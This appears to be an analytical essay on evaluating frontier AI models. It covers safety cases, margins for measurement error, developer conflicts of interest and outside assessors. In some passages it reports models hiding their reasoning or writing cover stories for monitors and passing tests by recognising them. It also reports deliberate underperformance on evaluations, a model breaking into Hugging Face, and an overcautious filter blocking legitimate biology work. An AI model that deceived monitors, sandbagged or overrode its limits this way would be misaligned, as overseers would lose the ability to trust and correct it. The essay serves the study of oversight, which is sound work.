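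Stelling and colleagues distinguish safety arguments based on inability (the model can't do the harm), control (other measures would prevent it) and alignment (the model is unlikely to attempt it). Before 2025, most releases relied on inability. OpenAI can no longer make that argument for Astra in cybersecurity, so it has to rely on the other two. It now needs to measure how often refusals and monitors fail, rather than how often the model succeeds at attacks.

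*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to encourage companies to write and share safety cases, and to consider using them to check compliance with future rules. Two years later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. Full safety cases remain an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour harder to predict than that of an aircraft or a reactor. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, use by staff and release to customers, with different protections at each stage and a review before the model moves to the next.

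A safety case doesn't reduce the error in the measurements it uses. If its conclusion requires four independent claims to be true, a developer who is 95% sure of each claim should be only about 81% sure of the conclusion. Setting out each claim lets readers make this calculation, which they couldn't do from a general statement that the safeguards are sufficient. The developer also chooses which claims to include, so the result depends heavily on whether a reviewer has the access and time to look for missing ones.

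### The dispute over unreleased models

In November 2026 the argument shifted to unreleased models. For *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies have models far more powerful than those on sale, and that many employees no longer believe the unreleased ones can be released safely. Some employees want to keep such models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones.

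Researchers told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the people monitoring them. If so, a model may pass a test for dangerous behaviour only because it recognised the test. Several employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. The Hugging Face break-in supports the claim about internal models, because the model responsible had never been released.

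The current rules apply less clearly to such models. California requires frameworks to cover internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules, applies its risk assessments to models released outside the company. It applies them to internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. Mills's sources are anonymous and describe models that outsiders can't test, so readers can't tell from their accounts which thresholds, if any, those models have crossed.

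## How much margin to leave for measurement error

A developer deciding whether to release a model can't be certain which side of a capability threshold the model is on, so it risks a false alarm about a safe model or a false clearance of a dangerous one. A wider safety margin reduces false clearances but causes more false alarms, so the right width depends on how much harm each mistake does.

### The cut-off

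Let C be the cost of a false alarm, including what users lose when safeguards block legitimate work. Let L be the loss from a false clearance, meaning the harm that safeguards would have prevented, minus what they would have cost. If the probability that the model is above the threshold is p, then adding safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and releasing the model without them has an expected loss of p × L. Safeguards are the better choice when the expected loss is larger, which happens when

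p > C/(C + L).

The cut-off is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, 9.1% if a false clearance is ten times as bad as the other mistake, and about 1% if it is a hundred times as bad.

The rule also applies outside AI. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) gives the same cut-off for approving a manufacturing capability. It describes the common practice of keeping a fixed distance from the limit as a rough version of the rule.

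### What a passed test is worth

To use the cut-off, the developer has to work out p from the test result. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of models like this one are dangerous, and that a test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe.

| | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Probability that a model that passes is dangerous |
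|---|---|---|---|
| Test detects 80% of dangerous models | 40 | 720 | 40/760, or 5.3% |
| Weak elicitation cuts detection to 50% | 100 | 720 | 100/820, or 12.2% |

If L is ten times C, the cut-off of 9.1% lies between these two probabilities. The developer should release the model without extra safeguards if it passes the stronger test, but add them if it passes the weaker one. The decision changes when the detection rate falls below 64%.

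Weak elicitation matters much less when the test flags the model. The probability that the model is dangerous is then 67% with the stronger test and 56% with the weaker one, both far above the cut-off.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the same rule in terms of odds and explains how to measure the detection rate. The tester runs the procedure on a positive control, a model already known to have the dangerous capability, and counts how often the procedure reveals it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the rate. The measured rate is also uncertain. If the procedure succeeds in 16 of 20 runs, the 95% interval runs from 56% to 94%, so the tester still can't be sure that the detection rate is above 64%. And if the new model deliberately underperforms while the control doesn't, the measured rate will be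 too high for the new model.

A high detection rate is of little use if the test flags safe models almost as often. If a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a pass divides the odds that a model is dangerous by nine. If it flags 90% of dangerous models but 85% of safe ones, a pass cuts those odds by only a third, and even five independent passes reduce the odds less than one pass on the better test. Runs are independent only if each uses a different operator or random seed and carries nothing over from the others.

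Kaur also calculates how many prompts a test needs if none of the model's answers is harmful. Suppose a regulator considers a missed danger 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and initially thinks the model equally likely to be dangerous or acceptable. If a dangerous model would answer 1% of prompts harmfully and an acceptable one 0.5%, the regulator needs 915 prompts. If both rates are 100 times lower, the number rises to about 92,000. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts.

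### From a probability to a safety margin

Many tests produce a score rather than a pass or fail. For these, the developer can turn the cut-off into a safety margin and act when

x + b + k × s ≥ T,

where x is the measured score, b a correction for known bias, s the standard error, and T the threshold. The multiple k depends on the cut-off. If the errors follow a bell curve and the developer has no other information about the model, k is 1.34 when L is ten times C, 2.33 when it is a hundred times C, and 3.09 when it is a thousand times C. The margin therefore grows slowly with the stakes.

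Suppose the threshold is 50% and the model scores 40%. Earlier models scored five points higher when experts retested them with better tools, so b is 5. If L is ten times C, the margin depends on the number of questions as follows.

| Questions | Standard error | Allowance for chance | Correction for bias | Total margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 points | 6.6 | 5 | 11.6 |
| 400 | 2.4 points | 3.3 | 5 | 8.3 |
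| 1,600 | 1.2 points | 1.6 | 5 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 0.7 | 5 | 5.7 |

The model is ten points below the threshold, so the developer should add safeguards after the 100-question test but not after the longer ones. The margin can't fall below five points, no matter how many questions the developer adds.

A longer test can make a wrong decision more likely if the bias is larger than the developer thinks. Suppose better elicitation would have added 12 points rather than the 5 the developer assumed, so that the model's true score is 52%, above the threshold. The developer would wrongly clear the model about 38% of the time with 100 questions, about 75% of the time with 400, and almost certainly with 10,000. This happens because the allowance for chance shrinks as the test gets longer, and that allowance was partly making up for the missing correction.

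The developer can fix this by treating the bias as uncertain. If the five-point correction could easily be off by four, the developer should replace s with √(s² + 4²). Even with 10,000 questions, the margin is then 10.4 points, which is enough to catch this model most of the time.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises testers to collect a larger sample when the confidence interval overlaps the threshold. This is good advice for the 100-question test, but with 1,600 questions, three quarters of the margin comes from bias, so the developer would gain more from better elicitation than from a larger sample.

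Past tests can help estimate the correction. In the simulated network attack described earlier, a tester limited to 10 million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 should have added about 5.8 steps to the result to estimate how far an attacker with 100 million tokens could get.

The European *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires developers who sign it to leave a margin. The margin must account for capability gains after the test, weak elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and safeguards that users get around. Developers must also describe their margins in a report to the EU's AI Office. But the code gives no formula or minimum size, so two developers could both comply with very different margins.

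### How late tests detect a crossing

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a theoretical model of testing over time. They place danger on a single scale and estimate a model's danger as the highest level that any test reveals. Their tests can miss a danger but never raise a false alarm, so the estimate is never too high. If the tests detect danger at a constant rate r per unit of the scale, the estimate falls short by about 1/r on average, and the probability that the tests haven't revealed that a model has crossed a danger threshold is e^(−rd) once the model is d units past it.

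In their illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and danger rises by one unit per time step. Testers notice the crossing after an average of half a step with a detection rate of 2, and 1.5 steps with a rate of 0.5. At the lower rate, they also have an almost 10% chance of missing it altogether. The shortfall at that rate is about two units, so a developer using the margin formula would act when the estimate reached 3, even before allowing for chance.

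The chance of missing a threshold crossing is much higher if nobody builds tests for the most dangerous models. When Bova and colleagues lowered the detection rate to 0.1 above level 6, that chance rose to 40% with the weaker tests but was only about 10% with the stronger ones. When they also moved the threshold above the point where the tests thinned out, it rose above 80% with both sets of tests. A developer therefore needs some tests harder than the threshold, as well as easier ones to see the threshold approaching. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends testing both at the critical level and within a margin of it.

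Bova and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration. They looked at evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, and concluded that detection rates would be hard to infer from the published results. They also expect some of their assumptions not to hold in practice. The model can show which gaps in testing are dangerous, but developers can't use it to decide how wide their margin should be.

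### When capability grows between tests

A margin that is wide enough on the day of the test shrinks as the developer keeps training the model. If the score rises by g points a month and the next test is t months away, the developer should add g × t to the left side of the formula. At two points a month, a ten-point margin is gone in five months.

In the 100-question example, a developer that tests every six months would have to add 12 points for growth, so it would have to act once the score reached about 27%. If it tested every month, it could wait until about 37%. More frequent testing therefore reduces false alarms without increasing the risk of a false clearance.

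METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) has the developer run light tests each time effective compute (the computation used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods) doubles, and after each later phase of training. The developer also fully reassesses its most capable models on the market at least every six months, with some exceptions. METR offers this as an example rather than a recommendation.

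Capability can still jump by more than its average growth rate would predict, as it did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the UK's hardest test network. A developer extrapolating from Sol's results would have had no reason to expect the jump. A large change in training is therefore a better reason to test again than the passage of time.

### Starting from an acceptable risk

The margin formula takes the threshold as given, but someone has to set it. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose starting from a risk threshold, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries have used such limits for decades. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator considers a plant unacceptable if a member of the public has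 more than a one in 10,000 chance of being killed by it in a year, and broadly acceptable if that chance is below one in a million.

A developer would work backwards from such a limit, tracing the steps from a capability to the harm to find the level of capability at which the risk becomes too high. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on the resulting capability thresholds, because capability is easier to measure than risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers still most often use capability thresholds as a proxy for risk instead of stating the likelihood and severity of harm.

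Koessler and colleagues also treat the balance between false clearances and false alarms as a deliberate choice, and recommend a larger margin for more serious and irreversible harm. Some regulators are stricter about large accidents than a comparison of expected losses would require. The Dutch nuclear industry accepts an accident that kills ten people with a probability of one in 100,000 a year, but accepts one that kills a hundred only if the probability is a hundred times lower, at one in 10 million.

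Developers can build in the same caution twice, though. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests setting a threshold as low as halfway to the level of a human expert. A developer that did this and then added a wide margin for measurement error would be applying a much stricter standard than either would produce alone.

### Unknown probabilities and losses

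One objection is that nobody knows the prior probability or the losses. Koessler and colleagues concede much of this. There are few past incidents to learn from, and experts have a poor understanding of how AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them.

But the developer often doesn't need exact values. In the worked example, the stronger test justifies release as long as a false clearance is less than 18 times as bad as a false alarm. With the weaker test, the limit is 7.2 times. If a false clearance is ten times as bad, the stronger test justifies release for any prior probability up to 31%, and the weaker one for any up to 15%. Experts whose estimates of the prior range from 5% to 25% can therefore agree on what to do after the stronger test but not after the weaker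 one, which is a good reason to improve the weaker test.

A developer that refuses to estimate the losses still makes an implicit judgement about their relative size when it decides whether to release a model. If it releases a model with a 5.3% chance of being dangerous, it is acting as if a false clearance were less than 18 times as bad as a false alarm.

Freese (2026) objects in *The Threshold Problem* that deciding how much risk other people must live with is a political choice, even if it looks mathematical. The person doing the calculation may have billions invested in going ahead. The objection is right, and the formula can't determine what C and L should be. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators should ideally set the limits, since they have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies. Writing down C and L at least lets the public see what it would be agreeing to.

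### Catastrophes and useful tools

If a false clearance could lead to a catastrophe, L should be the harm from the catastrophe multiplied by the increase in its probability. If L ignores probability, it may be so large that every model fails. Suppose the catastrophe would be a million times as bad as a false alarm, and releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would raise its probability by one in 100,000. Then L is ten times C. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was, which can make thresholds too strict.

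The cut-off also depends on the response, so a developer need not withhold a model just because it fails the rule for adding a filter. If no adequate safeguards exist and withholding the model costs five times as much as a filter would have, the cut-off rises from 9.1% to 33%, with L unchanged.

These replies don't always work. If releasing the model would raise the probability of the catastrophe by one in 100, L is 10,000 times C and the cut-off is about 0.01%. A developer starting from a prior of 20% would need six independent passes of the stronger test to get below that cut-off. Repeated tests are rarely independent, because they tend to miss the same things. The developer of such a model therefore has to rely on evidence that its safeguards work. Several companies have in effect accepted this by applying safeguards as a precaution.

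False alarms also harm people. A filter that blocks biology questions may delay medical research, and a patient who dies waiting for a treatment can't be brought back. These losses belong in C, which many developers might otherwise equate with lost sales. Revenue measures them poorly. Koessler and colleagues describe how shipping regulators estimated an industry's benefits from company revenue, and warn that the same method would miss much of the value of AI, such as fundamental scientific advances.

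Better safeguards can ease the conflict. Samwald and colleagues encourage methods that reduce biological risks without unduly reducing a model's usefulness in medicine. If a more precise filter reduced the harm from each false alarm by 85%, the cut-off in the example would fall from 9.1% to 1.5%, and k would rise from 1.34 to about 2.2, so the developer could leave a wider margin.

### Mistakes that can be undone

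A seller setting a price faces a similar uncertainty but has little need for a safety margin. In the earlier pricing example, misjudging a four-point lead by two points in either direction cost a quarter of the premium income. When C and L are equal, the cut-off is 50% and k is zero, so the seller can use its best estimate. It can also correct the price once it sees how customers respond. If Anthropic's first price for Claude 3.5 Haiku was a mistake, the company lost little more than a month of business.

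A false alarm can often be corrected in the same way. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's overcautious biology filter, and the harm was largely limited to users losing full access for two months.

A false clearance is harder to correct. Samwald and colleagues require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its risks become unacceptable. A company that sells access through its own servers can do this within hours, but it can't undo an attack that has already happened. Stelling and colleagues point out that aviation and nuclear power became safer partly by learning from accidents, and that some harms from AI could be too large or irreversible for that approach. Releasing a model in stages reduces L, because fewer people can misuse it before the developer notices a problem.

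A developer can't withdraw a model's weights after publishing them. Anyone can keep a copy, remove the safeguards, and apply better elicitation methods as researchers discover them. The allowance for future growth then has to cover years instead of the months until the next test. For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* considers a safety margin especially important for open models. A test result that justifies selling access to a model may therefore not justify publishing its weights.

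## When the same developer measures, sells and clears a model

OpenAI tests GPT-6.2 Astra, sells it, and decides whether it is safe enough to release. Anthropic does the same with Fable 5.2. A high score on a coding benchmark attracts customers, while a low score on a dangerous task lets the developer release the model sooner and with fewer restrictions. The developer therefore benefits when contamination and generous settings raise the coding score, and when weak elicitation lowers the score on the dangerous task.

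Developers have conflicting incentives when a skill is both dangerous and useful. Security firms want a model that finds software flaws, and Franzen reports that Anthropic's launch comparison for version 5.2 showed Mythos ahead on cyber and protein-design tests. A developer that understated such abilities to speed up a release would hide something its customers want to buy. Developers are probably more tempted to understate skills with few lawful customers, such as planning the release of a pathogen.

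### What the evidence shows about conduct

The best-documented case of selective reporting comes from the sales side. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions all had a true success rate of 64%, and each score had an independent standard error of 3.4 points, the best of them would score about 71% on average, without any improvement in the model or any false reporting.

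Meta promoted a version of Llama 4 on the leaderboard that was tuned for conversation and differed from the one it released. The leaderboard's operators added the released version, which ranked far lower, and promised to tighten their rules. They disputed parts of a later study.

A developer can still make its model look better by choosing which settings to compare. Anthropic compared Fable 5.2 at its second-highest effort setting with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort on FrontierCode 2.0, and Fable led by 49.1% to 41.1%. Carbon was in limited release, so Anthropic may have had no better score to quote. Fable did worse at its highest setting, which cost an average of $44.70 per task, so the published score comes from a setting that happened to do well. Readers know this only because Anthropic reported the weaker result in its system card.

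On safety, there is good evidence of the incentive but little evidence of misconduct. When OpenAI downgraded manipulation as a risk in its 2025 framework, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Fortune (2025) that one had to wonder whether the company was "simply focused on chasing revenues". Another researcher thought it reasonable to handle manipulation through OpenAI's terms of service. Etzioni was voicing a suspicion, as were the employees who described their fears about profit to Mills.

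There is also evidence of developers acting against their immediate interests. OpenAI rated Astra Critical and paused profitable work, and the UK institute's tests later supported the rating. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead. Amodei has an obvious interest in saying this, but also concedes that competition driving a race to the bottom is "very real".

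These cases have their own selection problem, because outsiders hear about models that a developer rates as dangerous but rarely about ones it wrongly rates as safe. The model that broke into Hugging Face is an exception. OpenAI had underestimated it. That might have been an honest mistake, or the expense of monitoring might have made the mistake easier to make.

### Whether safety reports support their conclusions

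Outside reviews, such as Epoch AI's of Mythos Preview, have supported some of the developers' claims more than others. Readers can also check some of the reasoning in a safety report without running tests.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) is a fairly detailed example. Both updated models exceeded the indicative thresholds on three of four biology tests for the High level, so OpenAI treated them as High. They exceeded neither of the two thresholds for Critical, although the overview lists three tests at that level. The conclusion that they fall below Critical relies on OpenAI's hypothesis that designing a new pathogen is an important bottleneck. If an expert could cause the same harm without designing one, the models' failure on those tests would offer little reassurance.

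OpenAI tested capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound", but later in the same report it correctly calls the results a lower bound. OpenAI also disclosed a statistically significant decline on a test of conversations about self-harm, but released the model because it saw no such decline in online experiments, whose data readers can't inspect.

Readers also can't rule out contamination without knowing what a model was trained on. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scored OpenAI zero on disclosure of how it acquired the training data for o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI had provided a single sentence about public, licensed and human-provided data, and the August 2026 report repeats it almost word for word.

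### How a safety judgement changes what is sold

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic charges the same price for both, but only vetted users in a programme called Project Glasswing can buy Mythos. The equal price has a safety advantage because if Mythos cost more per token, Anthropic would earn more by moving customers to it from Fable, and would have a reason to vet applicants loosely.

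When safeguards send some requests to a weaker model, as they did with Fable 5, the success rate a customer gets is

delivered success rate = (1 − d) × p + d × q,

where d is the share of requests diverted, p the stronger model's success rate and q the weaker one's. Suppose p is 80% and q is 60%. A software firm with 2% of its requests diverted gets 79.6%, and a biology laboratory with 90% diverted gets 62%. If a task is worth $5, the stronger model's lead is worth $1 per task on paper but only $0.10 to the laboratory. A retrained filter that diverted 85% fewer of its requests would raise its success rate to about 77%, with no change in either model.

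Restrictions can also keep out the people they are meant to protect. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would stop some agencies and businesses from using it to fix their own weaknesses.

Safeguards take computing power as well. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring runs classifiers on the model's internal activity at every token and adds roughly 20% to the computing required. OpenAI made this monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and had also applied it since 7 August whenever Astra, then unreleased, used tools. The 20% figure therefore covers training and internal use, not the computing needed to monitor customers' requests.

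It also doesn't show that customers pay for the monitoring. The developer has already paid for monitoring during training by the time it sets a price. Monitoring during use raises the cost of serving each request. If serving cost $3 of a $10 price and monitoring added 20% to that cost, the seller would need to charge another $0.60, or 6% more, to keep the same profit per token. But GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less than GPT-6 Astra did at launch, so other influences on the price have outweighed any increase from monitoring.

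The overhead of monitoring creates another conflict of interest, because a developer that judges a model to be just below Sol's level doesn't have to monitor the model's training this closely and can use the computing power for something else.

### General scores as safety triggers

Full safety tests are slow, so developers would like a quick way to tell when a new model needs them. One option is to run lighter tests if the model's general capability is close to that of an older model already judged safe. OpenAI tested the August versions of GPT-5.6 for dangerous capabilities again, rather than relying on similarity alone, before giving them the same ratings as their predecessors.

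A general score is an imprecise guide to a model's ability in a particular category. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If we treat that as an ordinary correlation, knowing a model's score in one category narrows the likely range of its score in another by only about 27%, since √(1 − 0.68²) is 0.73. The correlation is probably weaker among models of similar ability, which is where a developer would want to use it.

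In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different general measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Its logarithm is

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ,

where N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers also call this the pretraining loss, because they measure it after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

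overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. With natural logarithms, these correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70.

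A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each successive threshold. They would use perplexity and other tests to judge when a model had reached one. The first check would cover how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI has not yet specified the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass.

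Perplexity has advantages as an alarm because a developer can measure it before the later training that teaches a model to refuse requests, and the result doesn't depend on tools or clever prompts. Kaplan (2026), replying as Anthropic's chief science officer in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that perplexity can forecast a model's strength after pretraining.

Kaplan objects that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) relays his observation that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised the ECI scores of Anthropic's models but barely changed their loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds little difference in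 perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. In the period between those releases, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology, yet an alarm based on perplexity alone would have had almost no change to detect.

Caputo (2025) had warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* of the same weakness in laws that assume models become more capable through larger pretraining runs. Developers were already turning to longer reasoning instead.

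The two kinds of measure give different results for 2026 as well. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. The ECI and METR's own capability index show no such break. Three METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which raises benchmark scores but not the quality of next-token prediction.

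The disagreement matters for anyone setting a limit, because going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months at the recent rate and almost three years at the earlier rate.

Comparing scores across companies is harder still, because OpenAI measured its models on text from its own codebase, and Mowshowitz points out that scores also vary with the training data and with how a model divides text into tokens. A developer facing a perplexity limit could also stay within it while making its model more dangerous by putting more effort into reinforcement learning.

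A general capability score predicts a dangerous capability best when the models come from the same family, receive similar later training, and differ widely in general ability. It predicts poorly when a developer adds new tools, trains for a particular skill, or removes dangerous material from the training data. The score is therefore much better suited to triggering extra tests than to exempting a model from them. A mistaken exemption can lead the developer to clear an unsafe model, which is worse than running an unnecessary round of tests.

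### Outside checks and their limits

| Remedy | Access | Who pays | Limit on independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Often only versions close to release | Varies; the developer may supply computing or a fee | The developer chooses whom to invite |
| Government testing | Unreleased models with safeguards off, if the developer cooperates | Taxpayers | Political pressure, and reliance on the developer for access |
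| Embedded assessors | Selected internal models, records and staff | Transluce accepts no fee, but OpenAI covers its computing | OpenAI approves the staff and any further access |
| Published configurations and intervals | None needed | The developer, at little cost | The developer chooses which runs to publish |

Outside testing was already common in 2025. OpenAI listed the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as testers in its answers to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). It gave outside assessors both early versions and final candidates of o3. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the purpose of this testing as confirming safety claims or adding evidence to them.

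Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that external testing of a model's final version comes too late. The Hugging Face break-in happened much earlier in development, and many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't examine by testing the model. Apollo would benefit from more embedded evaluation work, but the break-in supports its argument.

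Governments have less to gain from a sale, and both companies now want them to do more. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks for stronger public institutions that can test models before release, and Amodei includes testing and auditing among five principles for legislation. But capacity is a problem, because a test that took months to build can quickly become too easy for new models, as Zero Energy did. Governments also have their own interests, and the June export controls showed that they can interrupt sales for weeks.

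Embedded assessors work inside the company that develops the model. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert human control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

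The access falls well short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its six weeks of access are "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI may request redactions. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models at the centre of the November dispute. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version of the report.

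Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

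The four also differ in how independent they are. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined.

One useful protection in the pilots is that Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo can also explain how redactions limit its conclusions. Readers can then give less weight to a favourable finding if the assessors couldn't see the relevant records.

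But the first assessments cover alignment and safeguards, not the benchmark scores that support a price or the capability tests that place a model above or below a threshold. The easiest way to improve those scores and tests is for developers to publish the model version, effort setting, tools, token budget, number of runs and confidence interval with every score. Buyers could then see when two models ran at different settings, and safety researchers could see how hard the testers had tried.

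Developers should also state how many versions and settings they tried before choosing the published result. This disclosure would have revealed the 27 versions of Llama 4. Outsiders can't verify that number from a launch announcement, but an embedded assessor could if the developer shared its test records.
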